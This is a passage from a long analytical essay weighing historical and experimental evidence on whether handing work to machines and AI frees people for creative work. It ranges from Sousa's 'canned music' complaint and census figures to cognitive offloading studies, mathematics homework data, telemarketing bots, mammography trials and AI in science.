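John Philip Sousa, the American bandmaster and march composer, made a more precise prediction about music. Sousa (1906), in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, complained of machines that sang or played the piano "in substitute for human skill, intelligence, and soul". The Talking Machine World (1906), a trade paper for the phonograph business, reprinted his main argument, that people were buying fewer instruments because automatic devices were replacing them, and that as a result the child "becomes indifferent to practice". Sousa reasoned that children put up with scales because someone had to play if the family wanted music at home. Once a machine supplied the music, they would stop practicing, and in time there would be no amateurs left.

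Unlike Baudelaire's fear, Sousa's depends only on listening being easier than learning to make music. It could come true even if machine music were bad and put no musician out of work. He was in effect disputing the last claim of the offloading argument, that people's skill and wish to create survive once a machine takes over.

Sousa had a financial stake in the debate. *John Philip Sousa and 'The Menace of Mechanical Music'* (Warfield, 2009) shows that his essay was part of a campaign for the 1909 copyright revision, which composers hoped would get them paid for recordings and piano rolls. Later writers have called him a hypocrite because his own band recorded widely, but he could have been right about children despite his financial stake and the recordings. Lost Magazine's *John Philip Sousa vs. "Canned Music"* notes that the first Columbia catalogue, in 1890, offered fifty cylinders by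 the Marine Band, which he then conducted, although he never entered the studio himself.

### Did people stop learning to play?

Piano sales are hard to interpret as a measure of how much music people made. American factories made more than 300,000 pianos a year around 1909, three years after Sousa's essay, and output stayed high into the 1920s before falling steeply late in the decade. But by the early 1920s, more than half of new pianos contained a player mechanism, so a family could use one without anyone learning to play. The later fall coincided with the spread of both radio and the car, and cars competed with pianos for household money.

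The closest thing to a record of music lessons is the census count of musicians and music teachers, which doesn't separate the two. The figures from 1910 onwards come from census tables reproduced on the history website DoHistory. The last column is each total divided by the workforce given in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930*.

| Year | Men | Women | Total | Per 1,000 workers |
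|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | – | – | 92,174 | 3.2 |
| 1910 | 54,832 | 84,478 | 139,310 | 3.7 |
| 1920 | 57,587 | 72,678 | 130,265 | 3.1 |
| 1930 | 85,517 | 79,611 | 165,128 | 3.4 |

The total grew by half in the decade when Sousa was writing, though the Census Bureau warns that many occupation counts from before 1910 are only roughly comparable with later ones. Between 1910 and 1920 it fell by 6%, and the whole fall was among women, whose number dropped by 14%. Most bands and orchestras hired men, so many of these women must have been teachers, and Sousa would have expected such a drop if fewer children were taking lessons. But office jobs were also opening to women in those years, and some piano teachers may have left to become typists while they still had pupils, so the census figures fit either explanation.

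The evidence on amateur playing is mostly anecdotal, and some of it counts against Sousa. The jazz cornettist Bix Beiderbecke taught himself as a teenager by playing along with records, learning from them what no one in his home town in Iowa could teach him. Contrary to Sousa's prediction, amateurs did not disappear, and millions of people still play the guitar or piano for pleasure. Recordings may still have reduced the share of people who learned to play, which would support a weaker version of his claim.

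### Theatre musicians and film actors

Recorded sound quickly took work from the musicians whom cinemas had employed to accompany silent films. From 1926 a film could carry its own recorded score, so one studio orchestra could replace the players in every cinema that showed it. Bunk's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* describes how the American Federation of Musicians responded in 1929 with an advertising campaign against "canned music". Newspapers put the campaign's cost at $500,000. An Associated Press caption reproduced by Flashbak says that cinema musicians across the country were losing work. Neither source gives a figure for how much work was lost.

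The census counted more musicians in 1930 than in 1920, but census takers then recorded people's usual occupation, so a violinist whom a cinema had dismissed in 1929 could still appear as a musician in 1930.

Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, carried out an econometric study of a related group, film actors, using data on nearly 10,000 people who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. The change from silent to sound film was associated with a substantial increase in the number of careers that ended, among minor actors as well as famous stars. It also raised the general risk that an actor's career would end.

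This is better evidence than the stories about theatre musicians, but it concerns a different kind of harm. Talking films still needed actors, but ones who could speak well on camera, so newcomers could replace established actors and acting as a whole could continue. Cinemas that installed loudspeakers no longer needed pianists.

The record player, which Sousa thought would make people passive, also gave musicians new things to make. Disc jockeys in the Bronx in the 1970s used two turntables to extend the drum passages of old records, and hip-hop grew out of their parties. The number of professional artists of all kinds in the United States also grew. According to the National Endowment for the Arts' *Artists in the Workforce* (2008), it more than doubled between 1970 and 1990, when artists made up 1.4% of the labour force, and then kept pace with the labour force until 2005. That count includes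 photographers and designers as well as painters and musicians, so the total is weak evidence about any one art.

### How far the comparison holds

Photography created so many jobs because each photograph needed a photographer. If a portrait takes a tenth of the labour it used to and customers order thirty times as many, the total work triples. An image generator can run on prompts from another program, so the labour in each picture can fall much further. If it falls to a ten-thousandth, a thousandfold increase in pictures leaves only a tenth of the work.

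One recorded orchestra could replace hundreds of cinema bands, but people still had to compose and play the music. Sousa and his allies could therefore ask for a share of the money, and in 1909 Congress granted composers two cents for each copy. A music generator needs human recordings for its training, but it can then produce a new song without anyone composing or performing it.

Artists today may also find it harder to do what painters did after 1839, which was to turn to work that cameras couldn't do. A camera could record only what stood in front of it, and for decades only in black and white, which left colour and imagined scenes to painters. Generators can produce both, and they can imitate a new style once they have enough examples to train on. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's fine-tuned models did this with the voices of individual authors. *Advances in Art* (2026) treats photography as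 a precedent but still calls the present situation "a genuinely novel philosophical crisis", because software can now approximate novelty and the appearance of personal expression. In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) are more hopeful, and expect taste and intent to keep their commercial value as technical execution becomes cheap. The history of photography gives them some support, since painters did find buyers for pictures that no camera could take, but those painters did not have to compete with a machine that could learn their new styles.

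Sousa's argument applies more easily to AI than Baudelaire's does. The phonograph removed one reason to learn an instrument, which was to have music in the house, but people who wanted a song of their own still had to write one or find someone who could. With AI, a teenager who wants a song about her friends can get one in a minute without learning to play or write music.

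## Does handing mental work to a tool free the mind for other thinking?

Cameras and phonographs took over work people had done with their eyes, hands and voices. Much of what generative AI takes over is thinking, so the offloading argument now depends partly on the claim that handing over one mental task can help someone think better about another. Psychologists have tested a small version of this claim with word lists and sums, and found that it holds under some conditions. But their tests measured remembering and calculating rather than inventing.

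### Why people offload

Working memory holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while a person uses it. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 in their head has to remember 1,410 (47 × 30) while working out 282 (47 × 6), and may well forget the first number in the process. If they write 1,410 down, the steps are the same, but they no longer have to remember the number and can give each step their full attention.

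Using an aid also takes some effort, so people have to choose between the aid and their own memory. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert explain this choice through metacognition, a person's awareness and judgement of their own mental abilities. For example, someone who expects to forget an appointment sets a reminder. That expectation may be wrong, and according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, such mistaken beliefs often drive the decision to offload.

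Gilbert has since measured how well people choose when to use reminders. In one of his tasks, participants earned ten points for each item they remembered unaided, or fewer points for each item they remembered with a reminder. Someone who remembers 55% of the items unaided and all of them with reminders would average 5.5 points per item from memory, so reminders are worth using if they earn six points per item but not if they earn five. Participants consistently used reminders more often than was best for their score. In related experiments, people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, however good their memory was. If people choose in the same way when they use chatbots, a novelist who doubts her dialogue may hand it over even though she writes it well.

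### What people gain by saving a list

Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015) tested whether offloading information helps people learn new information. In their first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, 20 students studied pairs of computer files, each containing ten common nouns. They studied the first file for 20 seconds, either saved it to a folder or closed it without saving, and then studied the second for 20 seconds. They remembered more words from the second file when they had saved the first. A second experiment with 48 students produced the same result, which psychologists call the saving-enhanced memory effect.

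The effect also occurs without a computer. In *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, participants studied printed lists and either filed the first in a folder or shredded it. They remembered more of the second list when they had kept the first.

Saving old material helps people remember new material for at least two reasons, according to *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (Runge, Frings and Tempel, 2020). The paper reports evidence that people take in new material better after saving the old, and that the old material interferes less when they try to recall the new. Its three experiments also replicated the benefit and extended it from words to movements.

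Better learning is the more promising of these reasons for the offloading argument, because it suggests that people have spare attention they could use for something else. Interference is greatest between similar things, so offloading one list of nouns might help someone recall another list without helping them write a scene.

Arithmetic is a better test, since sums don't resemble word lists. In a 2019 experiment by Runge and colleagues, participants saved or deleted a list and then solved modular arithmetic problems, such as whether 7 and 4 differ by a multiple of 3. They did better after saving the list than after deleting it. This is the best evidence here that offloading helps with a different kind of thinking, although the test had only five problems.

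Storm has suggested that saving information may also help people have new ideas, because having a new idea often requires forgetting an old one. That is close to the claim that offloading frees the mind for other thinking, but his experiments with Stone measured only memory for nouns.

In *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading*, Burnett and Richmond (2025) pooled the results of many experiments in two meta-analyses and found that aids help people with memory tasks. The benefit was greater when people had to use an aid than when they could choose, perhaps because some who could choose did not use an aid that would have helped them. Using an aid also narrowed the differences in performance between people, more so among adults than among children. But better performance on a memory task with an aid does not show that people think better about something else afterwards.

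### When the benefit disappears

Storm and Stone also told some students that the saved file might not be there later. These students remembered the second list no better when they had saved the first, presumably because they kept trying to remember the first list in case they needed it. A chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes could have a similar effect, since a person who has to keep checking its work is still thinking about the task.

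The benefit may also be brief. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) mentions an experiment by Geissler and colleagues in which saving information improved performance on the first five arithmetic problems, but not on all fifteen taken together.

In their own experiments, Fabrizio and colleagues found little evidence that taking screenshots frees the mind for other tasks. They ran seven experiments with 892 students, recording their general designs and hypotheses in advance. Students looked at pictures of artworks on their phones and took screenshots of some or all of them. In the arithmetic experiment, students who took screenshots solved an average of 10.4 problems in a minute, compared with 11.6 for students who only looked, a difference that could be due to chance. Taking screenshots did harm memory. When tested later, students who had taken them recognised 61% of the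 pictures, compared with 88% for those who had only looked. Across the seven experiments, the only benefit was a modest boost in recall for a second set of pictures, which appeared only with particular methods and very lenient scoring.

In most of these experiments the students were not trying to memorise anything, so they probably had little to offload. Saving information frees attention only if a person would otherwise be working to remember it. The same limit applies to AI. A writer who worries all morning about an unfinished tax return may write better once software has completed it, but a writer who had forgotten about the return saves only the time it would have taken.

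Even the successful experiments lasted only minutes, and the experimenter always supplied the next task. Students who saved a list immediately got another list or a set of sums. Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns people creative work when their tax return is finished, and they may use the spare attention to worry about something else.

### What people remember less well

Offloading also has a drawback, which *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) measured with a copying task. In the study, 172 students rebuilt patterns of 12 pictures on a tablet that never showed the model and the copy together. They could memorise several pictures at a time or keep looking back at the model, using the screen as an outside memory. For half of the students, the researchers delayed the model by two seconds to discourage looking back.

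| | No delay | Two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average looks at the model per pattern | 3.61 | 2.31 |
| Seconds per pattern, leaving out the delays | 49.3 | 55.1 |
| Pictures put in the right place in a later surprise test, out of 12 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Students who could look back freely worked about 10% faster than those who had to wait two seconds, but later remembered about 16% less. The researchers checked whether the delay helped memory by giving students extra time to rehearse, and concluded that looking back less often explained most of the difference in memory.

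People can avoid much of this harm to memory if they know they will need the material. In a second experiment, students who expected the memory test looked back less and remembered more. In a third, some students had to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test almost completely made up for the effect on their memory. A musician who uses a chord chart while trying to learn a song may therefore remember it almost as well as one who plays without a chart.

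A more famous finding about memory and technology is less reliable. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. Other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of that work, so *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats it as history rather than evidence.

Programmers who delegate to AI can lose understanding as well as memory. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment with 52 developers learning an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a later comprehension quiz, especially if they had the AI write the code, according to a summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026).

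Oertel and colleagues asked whether people understand code they have just produced with AI. Their 35 participants completed one short programming task alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's code and asked the participant to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task showed significantly lower comprehension.

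The participants saved time while programming with the chatbot, but Oertel and colleagues suggest that some of the work may only have been postponed, because someone has to understand the code before they can correct or extend it. In the formula for creative hours, *s* should be the time saved after subtracting this later work, which may be much less than the time saved at first. If nobody ever needs to understand the code, nothing has to be subtracted, and this will happen more often as AI gets better at repairing its own code.

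### Cognitive surrender

A programmer who accepts a chatbot's whole solution with little scrutiny has gone beyond offloading to what two researchers named "cognitive surrender." One of them, Nave, says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that people who surrender do not notice they have handed over the decision.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, looked for this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Each question had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

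In the main part of the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people working alone.

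The 80% figure overstates how often people surrendered to the chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake unaided. Shaw and Nave also count every wrong answer that a person follows as surrender, though they could not observe how much thought the person gave it first.

The comparison with people working alone is fairer, and it still shows a large effect. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points on questions where the chatbot was wrong, and people consulted it on 53% of those questions. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, each 100 consultations turned about 27 right answers into wrong ones.

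Despite this surrender, people with access to the chatbot got about 51% of the questions right, averaged over its right and wrong answers, five points more than those working alone. Wharton Executive Education accepts that deferring to AI can be rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate. Current systems make far fewer mistakes than this rigged chatbot did, so deferring to them on such questions would usually improve a person's score.

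Accuracy is mostly irrelevant to creative work. A songwriter who accepts a chatbot's chorus has not made an error, and the chorus may be better than hers would have been, but she has not written it. Surrender may also be harder to notice in creative work, because nobody can tell a poet within seconds that a line is incorrect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who were paid for right answers and told immediately whether each answer was correct rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% for the others.

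The experiments also gave people nothing else to think about, so they cannot show whether the effort people saved went into better thinking elsewhere.

### Study time and mathematics

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much longer period, using ten years of students' homework records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, including 3.2 million records of students learning a topic. It compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but a graph problem requires reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one type with the change in the other. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both types equally, such as a weaker intake of students.

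After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, and there was no detectable change for Grade 5 students.

In a separate set of placement tests, response times on word problems fell only when nobody was supervising, which suggests that students had not simply become quicker at such problems.

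In supervised placement tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% would otherwise have answered correctly, about 53% did. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were using AI during the test.

No one observed the students using AI. The records of study time and test results also come from different groups of students, so the data cannot show that the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later failed. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. AI use still seems a likely explanation, partly because a randomised experiment had a similar result. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 while they practised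 mathematics. These students did 48% better than the others during practice and 17% worse in an exam without AI.

The ALEKS students saved time, as the offloading argument predicts. Some may have spent it on music or drawing, but the platform recorded only their math work.

### Office workers and essay writers

Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The data are self-reported, and the correlation does not necessarily mean that trusting AI makes people think less. People may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little critical thinking anyway.

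According to *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026), workers in the survey reported a shift from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to integrating AI's output, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. AI had therefore freed them for other thinking, but much of that thinking was about AI's work rather than the philosophy and poetry that Walker had expected people with machines to take up.

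Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Some used ChatGPT, some used a search engine and some had no help. The more help people had, the weaker the connectivity between regions of their brains. ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83% could not accurately quote from what they had just written. In the final session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and remained less engaged, but only 18 participants were left by then.

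Kohrs and colleagues (2026) have since published a comment documenting problems with the analysis and reporting, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats the findings as suggestive at most. Weaker connectivity during a task is also not damage. Using a calculator presumably takes less mental work than long division, which is why people do it. Participants' failure to quote their essays is easier to interpret, because people have little reason to remember sentences they did not compose. It suggests, regardless of the connectivity results, that many of the essays were barely the participants' own work.

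### Calculators and writing

Past worries about tools for thinking have often proved exaggerated. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato tells of an Egyptian king who rejects the invention of writing because he thinks it will make people forgetful and let them seem wise when they are not. The king was partly right, since few people now learn long poems by heart. But writing also let people compose novels and long mathematical proofs, which hardly anyone could have worked out or preserved in memory alone.

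The evidence on calculators is more systematic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses of classroom studies, one of 79 studies by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and one of 54 by Ellington (2003). Both found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Hembree and Dessart found an exception in Grade 4, where sustained use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils, who were still learning arithmetic.

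Another meta-analysis, of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weaker evidence that technology is harmless, because people whose memory is failing may give up using computers.

These results are a good reason to doubt that AI will make people generally less intelligent, but they are less reassuring about people's skill at the particular work they hand over. A pupil with a calculator still has to realise that a problem calls for multiplication, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem and leave the pupil with nothing to practise.

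How people use AI therefore matters more than whether they use it. Ru separates carrying out a step from deciding what the work is for, what counts as good and when to stop. A film composer who writes a score and has AI copy out the part for each instrument still makes all of those decisions. One who accepts AI's theme and spends a week orchestrating it has done far more work himself but has let AI set the direction. Ru cites a 2026 discussion by Cash and colleagues, who think that repeatedly handing over an activity may stop people from learning or keeping that specific skill, but warn against predicting a broad decline in basic mental ability. On that view, a composer risks getting worse at whichever task he regularly gives to AI, whether that is copying parts or writing themes.

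## When machines take over routine recognition, do people do more creative work?

Many employers hope to divide work like a composer who gives AI only the copying. A machine sorts applications, screens calls or searches images for patterns, and people do whatever needs invention. This is the strongest form of the offloading argument, because the machine does the dull work and employees already have creative tasks to do, so the argument doesn't depend on people choosing to do creative work in their free time.

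A field experiment with telephone sales staff found that people can do more creative work when AI takes over routine tasks. AI has also taken over routine work in radiology and scientific research, but there is less evidence that people in those fields do more creative work as a result.

### Who makes the claim

The boldest predictions tend to come from companies that sell automation, or from research done with them. Goldsmiths' *Artificial Intelligence will make us more human by eliminating workplace drudgery* reported on the London college's project with IPsoft, an automation company. The researchers predicted that machines would soon do more than 80% of repetitive tasks, while people would still do 80% of the work ranging from generating ideas to solving complex problems. Chris Brauer, speaking for the Goldsmiths team, said that AI would free people's minds for "innovation and creativity".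 IPsoft's chief executive added that machines would probably never be able to do the work left to people. These forecasts were about an idealised company, and the team had not measured results in a real one.

Elsevier, a scientific publisher that also sells AI research tools, makes a similar claim about scientists. In *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, it says that handing over tasks such as finding and summarising new studies lets them focus on deeper analysis and creative thinking. It reports that 61% use AI for these tasks, but this figure doesn't measure what they do with any time they save.

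Some academics without a commercial interest have also been hopeful. Julian Birkinshaw of London Business School argued that machines' creativity is narrowly limited because they draw inferences from past experience. This became harder to believe once AI systems began proving new theorems. The researchers who ran the sales experiment were more cautious. AI "is sold as" freeing employees for creative work, according to a research summary from Temple University (2025), and the researchers wanted to know whether it does.

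### An experiment with sales calls

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, tested the claim at a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. Agents first called customers and followed a script to find out whether they were interested in a card. They then answered interested customers' questions and tried to persuade them to apply.

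In the experiment, a voice bot took over the scripted stage of each call and passed interested customers to a human agent. RealKM's *Using AI to augment creativity* (2024) reports that nearly 97% of customers could not tell during the first two or three minutes that they were talking to a machine. The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers either to teams that used the bot or to all-human teams. Forty agents took part, half of them with the bot, and all came from the company's best or worst third of performers.

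The researchers defined creativity as finding useful and novel solutions to customers' problems. They measured it by the share of questions outside the training material that an agent answered successfully. For example, a fisherman might ask how he could manage repayments when his income arrives twice a year. If the script doesn't cover this, the agent has to work out an answer. Using a share was sensible because agents who talk only to interested customers will hear more unusual questions, and could answer more of them without being more inventive.

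Agents with the bot did 2.33 times as well on this measure as those without it, and their customers were almost twice as likely to take a card. The researchers attributed the whole rise in sales to the better answers. Among the top performers, the improvement was 2.8-fold.

Interviews with 28 of the agents suggest why the gains were so uneven. Without the bot, agents had spent most of their time on unanswered calls, hang-ups and refusals. In Temple University's *AI won't take your job* (2025), Luo puts the usual refusal rate for cold calls at 90%. With the bot, nearly every call was a real conversation. The skilled agents used the extra practice to devise new scripts, and said their mood improved. The weaker agents lost the boring but undemanding calls and now faced one demanding customer after another. They felt nervous and demoralised, and had few new ideas for handling difficult questions.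 Luo, Jia and colleagues call this a "double loss" in *From Mundane to Creative*, since these agents lacked the skill for the harder calls and also had a bad experience of working with AI.

This is the best direct evidence for the offloading argument, because the researchers assigned customers at random and measured what agents did on real calls. But it comes from one company and 40 people, none of them average performers. The creativity was also modest. A good answer about a credit card is new and has value, so it counts as creative activity here, but the experiment is no evidence that the agents became more inventive at anything else.

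The agents also got no time off. The company filled the time saved with harder calls, which increased creative work because those calls were the creative part of the job. The formula for creative hours would leave out this gain, since it counts only time that the person keeps. An employer can therefore keep all the time saved and still increase creative work, provided that the rest of the job requires some.

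The gain may not last. Skilled agents added their new scripts to the bot's knowledge bank, and once an answer is there, agents no longer need to create one for the next person who asks. The bot was also an older system that stuck to simple, scripted exchanges. A current language model can improvise, so a company could now let it try the persuading too. All of the agents recognised that AI might eventually replace them.

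### Radiology

Radiology is the best-known example of a job that consists partly of recognition. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that AI would soon end the profession, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Although reading scans is skilled work rather than creative activity in the sense used here, radiology can show how much time a machine saves by taking over recognition and what radiologists then do with that time.

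The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. In most European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about one in 200 leads to a cancer diagnosis. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden compared this with a system in which AI scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

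The table combines whole-trial results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
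| Cancers found in the two years after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not make them miss more cancers.

However, radiologists still had to do the dullest part of the work. In the trial's interim results, about three-quarters of the women in the AI group had scores of 7 or below. Radiologists found six cancers among these 30,464 women, or about one for every 5,000 scans. AI removed the second reading of these scans, but a radiologist still had to look at every one.

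The time saved was also a small part of the job. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated the saving if AI replaced one of the two readers in Norway's national programme. Radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so halving that would free 4.5%, or about an hour and a half in a 35-hour week. This estimate is generous, because they allowed a minute for each reading when the measured average was 41 seconds.

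Extra follow-up work could cancel even that saving. Each woman called back takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. If AI led Norwegian centres to call back 5.5% of women instead of 3.2%, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI had saved. This scenario is probably too pessimistic, since MASAI's recall rate was only 8% higher with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gommers hopes AI will let radiologists "focus on other clinical tasks" and so shorten waiting times, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). That would be a good use of an hour and a half, but it would be more medical work, not creative work. The published results do not show how radiologists used the time.

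Hinton's prediction has failed so far. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of practising radiologists in the United States grew by 12% between 2010 and 2025, which kept the rate at a little over 11 per 100,000 people. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. American hospitals offered 1,241 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2026, about 3% more than the year before, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026* (2026). Applications had fallen by 14% since 2023. Some students may have chosen other fields because they believed Hinton, but the figures do not show their reasons.

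Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. A 2025 article by Deena Mousa, summarised in Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, reports that they spend 36% of their time interpreting images and most of the rest on patients, teaching and administration. Only 48% of radiologists used AI. Demand has also grown, and Reed Smith's *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists’ services?* points to an ageing population and a growing number of scans. As with Mill's loom, more demand can use up the time the machine saves.

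Even some vendors do not promise to free up radiologists' time. Prashant Warier, who founded the radiology company Qure.ai, said in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) that its product was "more about early diagnosis than reducing workload". Hovda and colleagues likewise think the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers. On this evidence, AI has improved the results of radiologists' work more than it has changed how they spend their time.

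### Why the bottleneck moves in science

In science, people often do the creative and routine parts of a project themselves, so time saved on one could easily go to the other. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

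In an invented example, a biologist has 40 hours a week, and each project takes 10 hours to devise and 30 to test. AI then saves seven hours on each project.

| Case | Hours devising | Hours testing | Projects finished per week | Ideas added to backlog per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| AI speeds up devising, and she uses the spare time to finish more projects | 3.6 | 36.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
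| AI speeds up devising, and she still devises for 10 hours | 10 | 30 | 1 | 2.3 |
| AI speeds up testing | 12.1 | 27.9 | 1.2 | 0 |

Suppose a scientist divides her time between devising ideas and testing them. If AI speeds up the devising, she can finish more projects only by spending less time on ideas and more on testing. If she spends as long on ideas as before, she gets no more results and her backlog of untested ideas grows. She can finish more projects and also spend more time on ideas only if AI speeds up the testing. This example treats testing as uncreative, which is unfair to people who design clever experiments, but much laboratory work is repetitive.

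In science, AI often speeds up devising ideas, whereas the offloading argument assumes it will speed up the routine stage. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that read, refined hypotheses and interpreted data in hours, work that would take a research team weeks or months. But growing cells in a dish or following patients for two years takes as long as before. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because computers can check many proofs.

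The survey relied on the scientists' own estimates of their savings, and two of the three organisations behind the study, Google and Google DeepMind, develop AI. A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, since it may mean that scientists have more good ideas than before and can choose among them. But the figures do not show how many of the ideas came from the scientists rather than the AI.

More output from each scientist does not guarantee more variety. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that AI tools increase the influence of individual scientists but narrow the range of subjects that science as a whole covers.

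One often-quoted paper on this question is unreliable. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported that more than a thousand materials scientists discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool but enjoyed their work less, partly because the tool had taken over much of the work of generating ideas. Like the sales experiment, it also reported that the most able people gained most. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn, so none of its results should count as evidence.

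### When dividing the work helps

The sales experiment succeeded partly because agents could start on the harder calls as soon as the bot had removed the easy ones. A scientist who faces a long wait for the laboratory cannot test a new hypothesis right away, and the mammography trial only reduced the number of scans radiologists had to read.

Which workers AI helps most depends on which part of the work it does. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less skilled agents became faster and gave better answers, while the most skilled became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in telephone sales. The sales bot did the easy work and left agents the hard part, which suited those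 who were already good at it. The support assistant helped with the hard part, so weaker agents gained more, though some of the thinking behind their better answers came from the AI.

A company that wants more creative work from its staff may therefore do better with a bot that only screens calls, but it will have to train its weaker agents. Beginners may also learn the job from easy calls. If the bot takes all of those, the company could find it harder to develop the skilled agents who benefit from it.

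People also differ in how they use AI's help. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity*, randomly gave some employees of a technology consultancy access to ChatGPT. The study involved 250 employees in China, according to National Law Review's *Does generative AI actually enhance creativity in the workplace?* Supervisors who did not know the study's purpose rated the work of employees with ChatGPT as more creative, and outside judges agreed. The benefit went mainly to people who planned their work, checked whether their approach was succeeding and changed it when it was not. Employees rated their own habits after the week's work, so those who had done well with ChatGPT may have given themselves more credit for planning.

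The arrangement also assumes that people are better than the machine at the part they keep. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked out diagnoses from written case descriptions, an open-ended task that people would expect to keep if AI took over only recognition. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was only one trial, and written cases leave out questioning and examining a patient. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and such results would give an employer a reason to hand over the open-ended part as well.

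## Who keeps the time that machines save, and what is it spent on?

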